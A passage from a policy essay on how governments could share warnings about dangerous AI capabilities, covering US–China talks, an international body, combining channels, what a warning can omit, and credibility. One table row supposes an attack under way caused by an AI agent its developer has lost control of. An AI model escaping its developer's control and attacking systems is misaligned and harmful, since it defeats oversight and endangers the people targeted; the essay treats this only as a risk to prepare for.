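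Governments may keep sharing warnings for longer if they keep politics out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the wider dialogue be a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. It also recommends that each side send technical experts along with senior officials. Leaving out these topics would avoid the argument that derailed the 2024 talks, though China may see little reason to discuss safety if it can't raise the controls it cares about most.

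An international body would reach the most hospitals, but it lacks the support it would need. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and it has grown to 37 members, mostly developing countries, The Standard reports. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. A body with as many members as the health regulations, which cover 196 countries, also couldn't keep a warning secret. If each country had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one would is about 98%.

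The three designs could work together because they suit different kinds of information. A government could send test results to a few allies as soon as it had confirmed a capability, use the channel with its rival for accidents, and give every country defensive advice by the time the developer announced the model. National computer emergency teams already exchange advice on software flaws, so countries could share defensive advice without waiting for a new international body.

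### What a warning can leave out

The nuclear convention works partly because a neighbour can take shelter without knowing how the reactor was built. A warning about an AI capability could likewise give people abroad something to do without explaining how the model does it:

| Fact | What foreign defenders can do with it | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Which outdated programs to replace, and by when | Start work at once | Very little, since the advice would be sensible anyway |
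| Which sectors are most exposed | Decide whom to warn first | That somebody may have found a new way to attack them |
| How soon comparable models will be public | Set a deadline and a budget | How far ahead the leading developer thinks it is |
| That a model has crossed an agreed threshold | Justify the expense to ministers | That the ability is possible |
| That someone has stolen a model's weights | Hurry | That copies exist outside the developer's control |
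| That an attack under way is an accident | Hold off retaliating and ask for help | That a developer has lost control of an agent |

The first three rows are the safest to share with everyone. The fourth is better kept among allies until the developer announces the model. The sender would leave out the prompts and tools the testers used, any unpatched flaws, and how the developer trained the model.

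A warning with so little detail is hard to believe, especially from a rival. Chinese officials might suspect that Washington wanted them to waste money or slow their own developers. The sender could include a hash of the full report, as Anthropic does with its list of flaws, and publish the report once the danger had passed. Over several years this could build a record of honest warnings, but it wouldn't help officials decide whether to believe the first warning.

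Biological findings are harder to share without revealing the danger. A government could safely tell hospitals to replace an old program, but if it warned DNA companies abroad that their screening no longer caught some designs, would-be attackers could learn the same thing from a leak. If a better screening method already existed, the government could give it to the companies and describe it as a routine upgrade.
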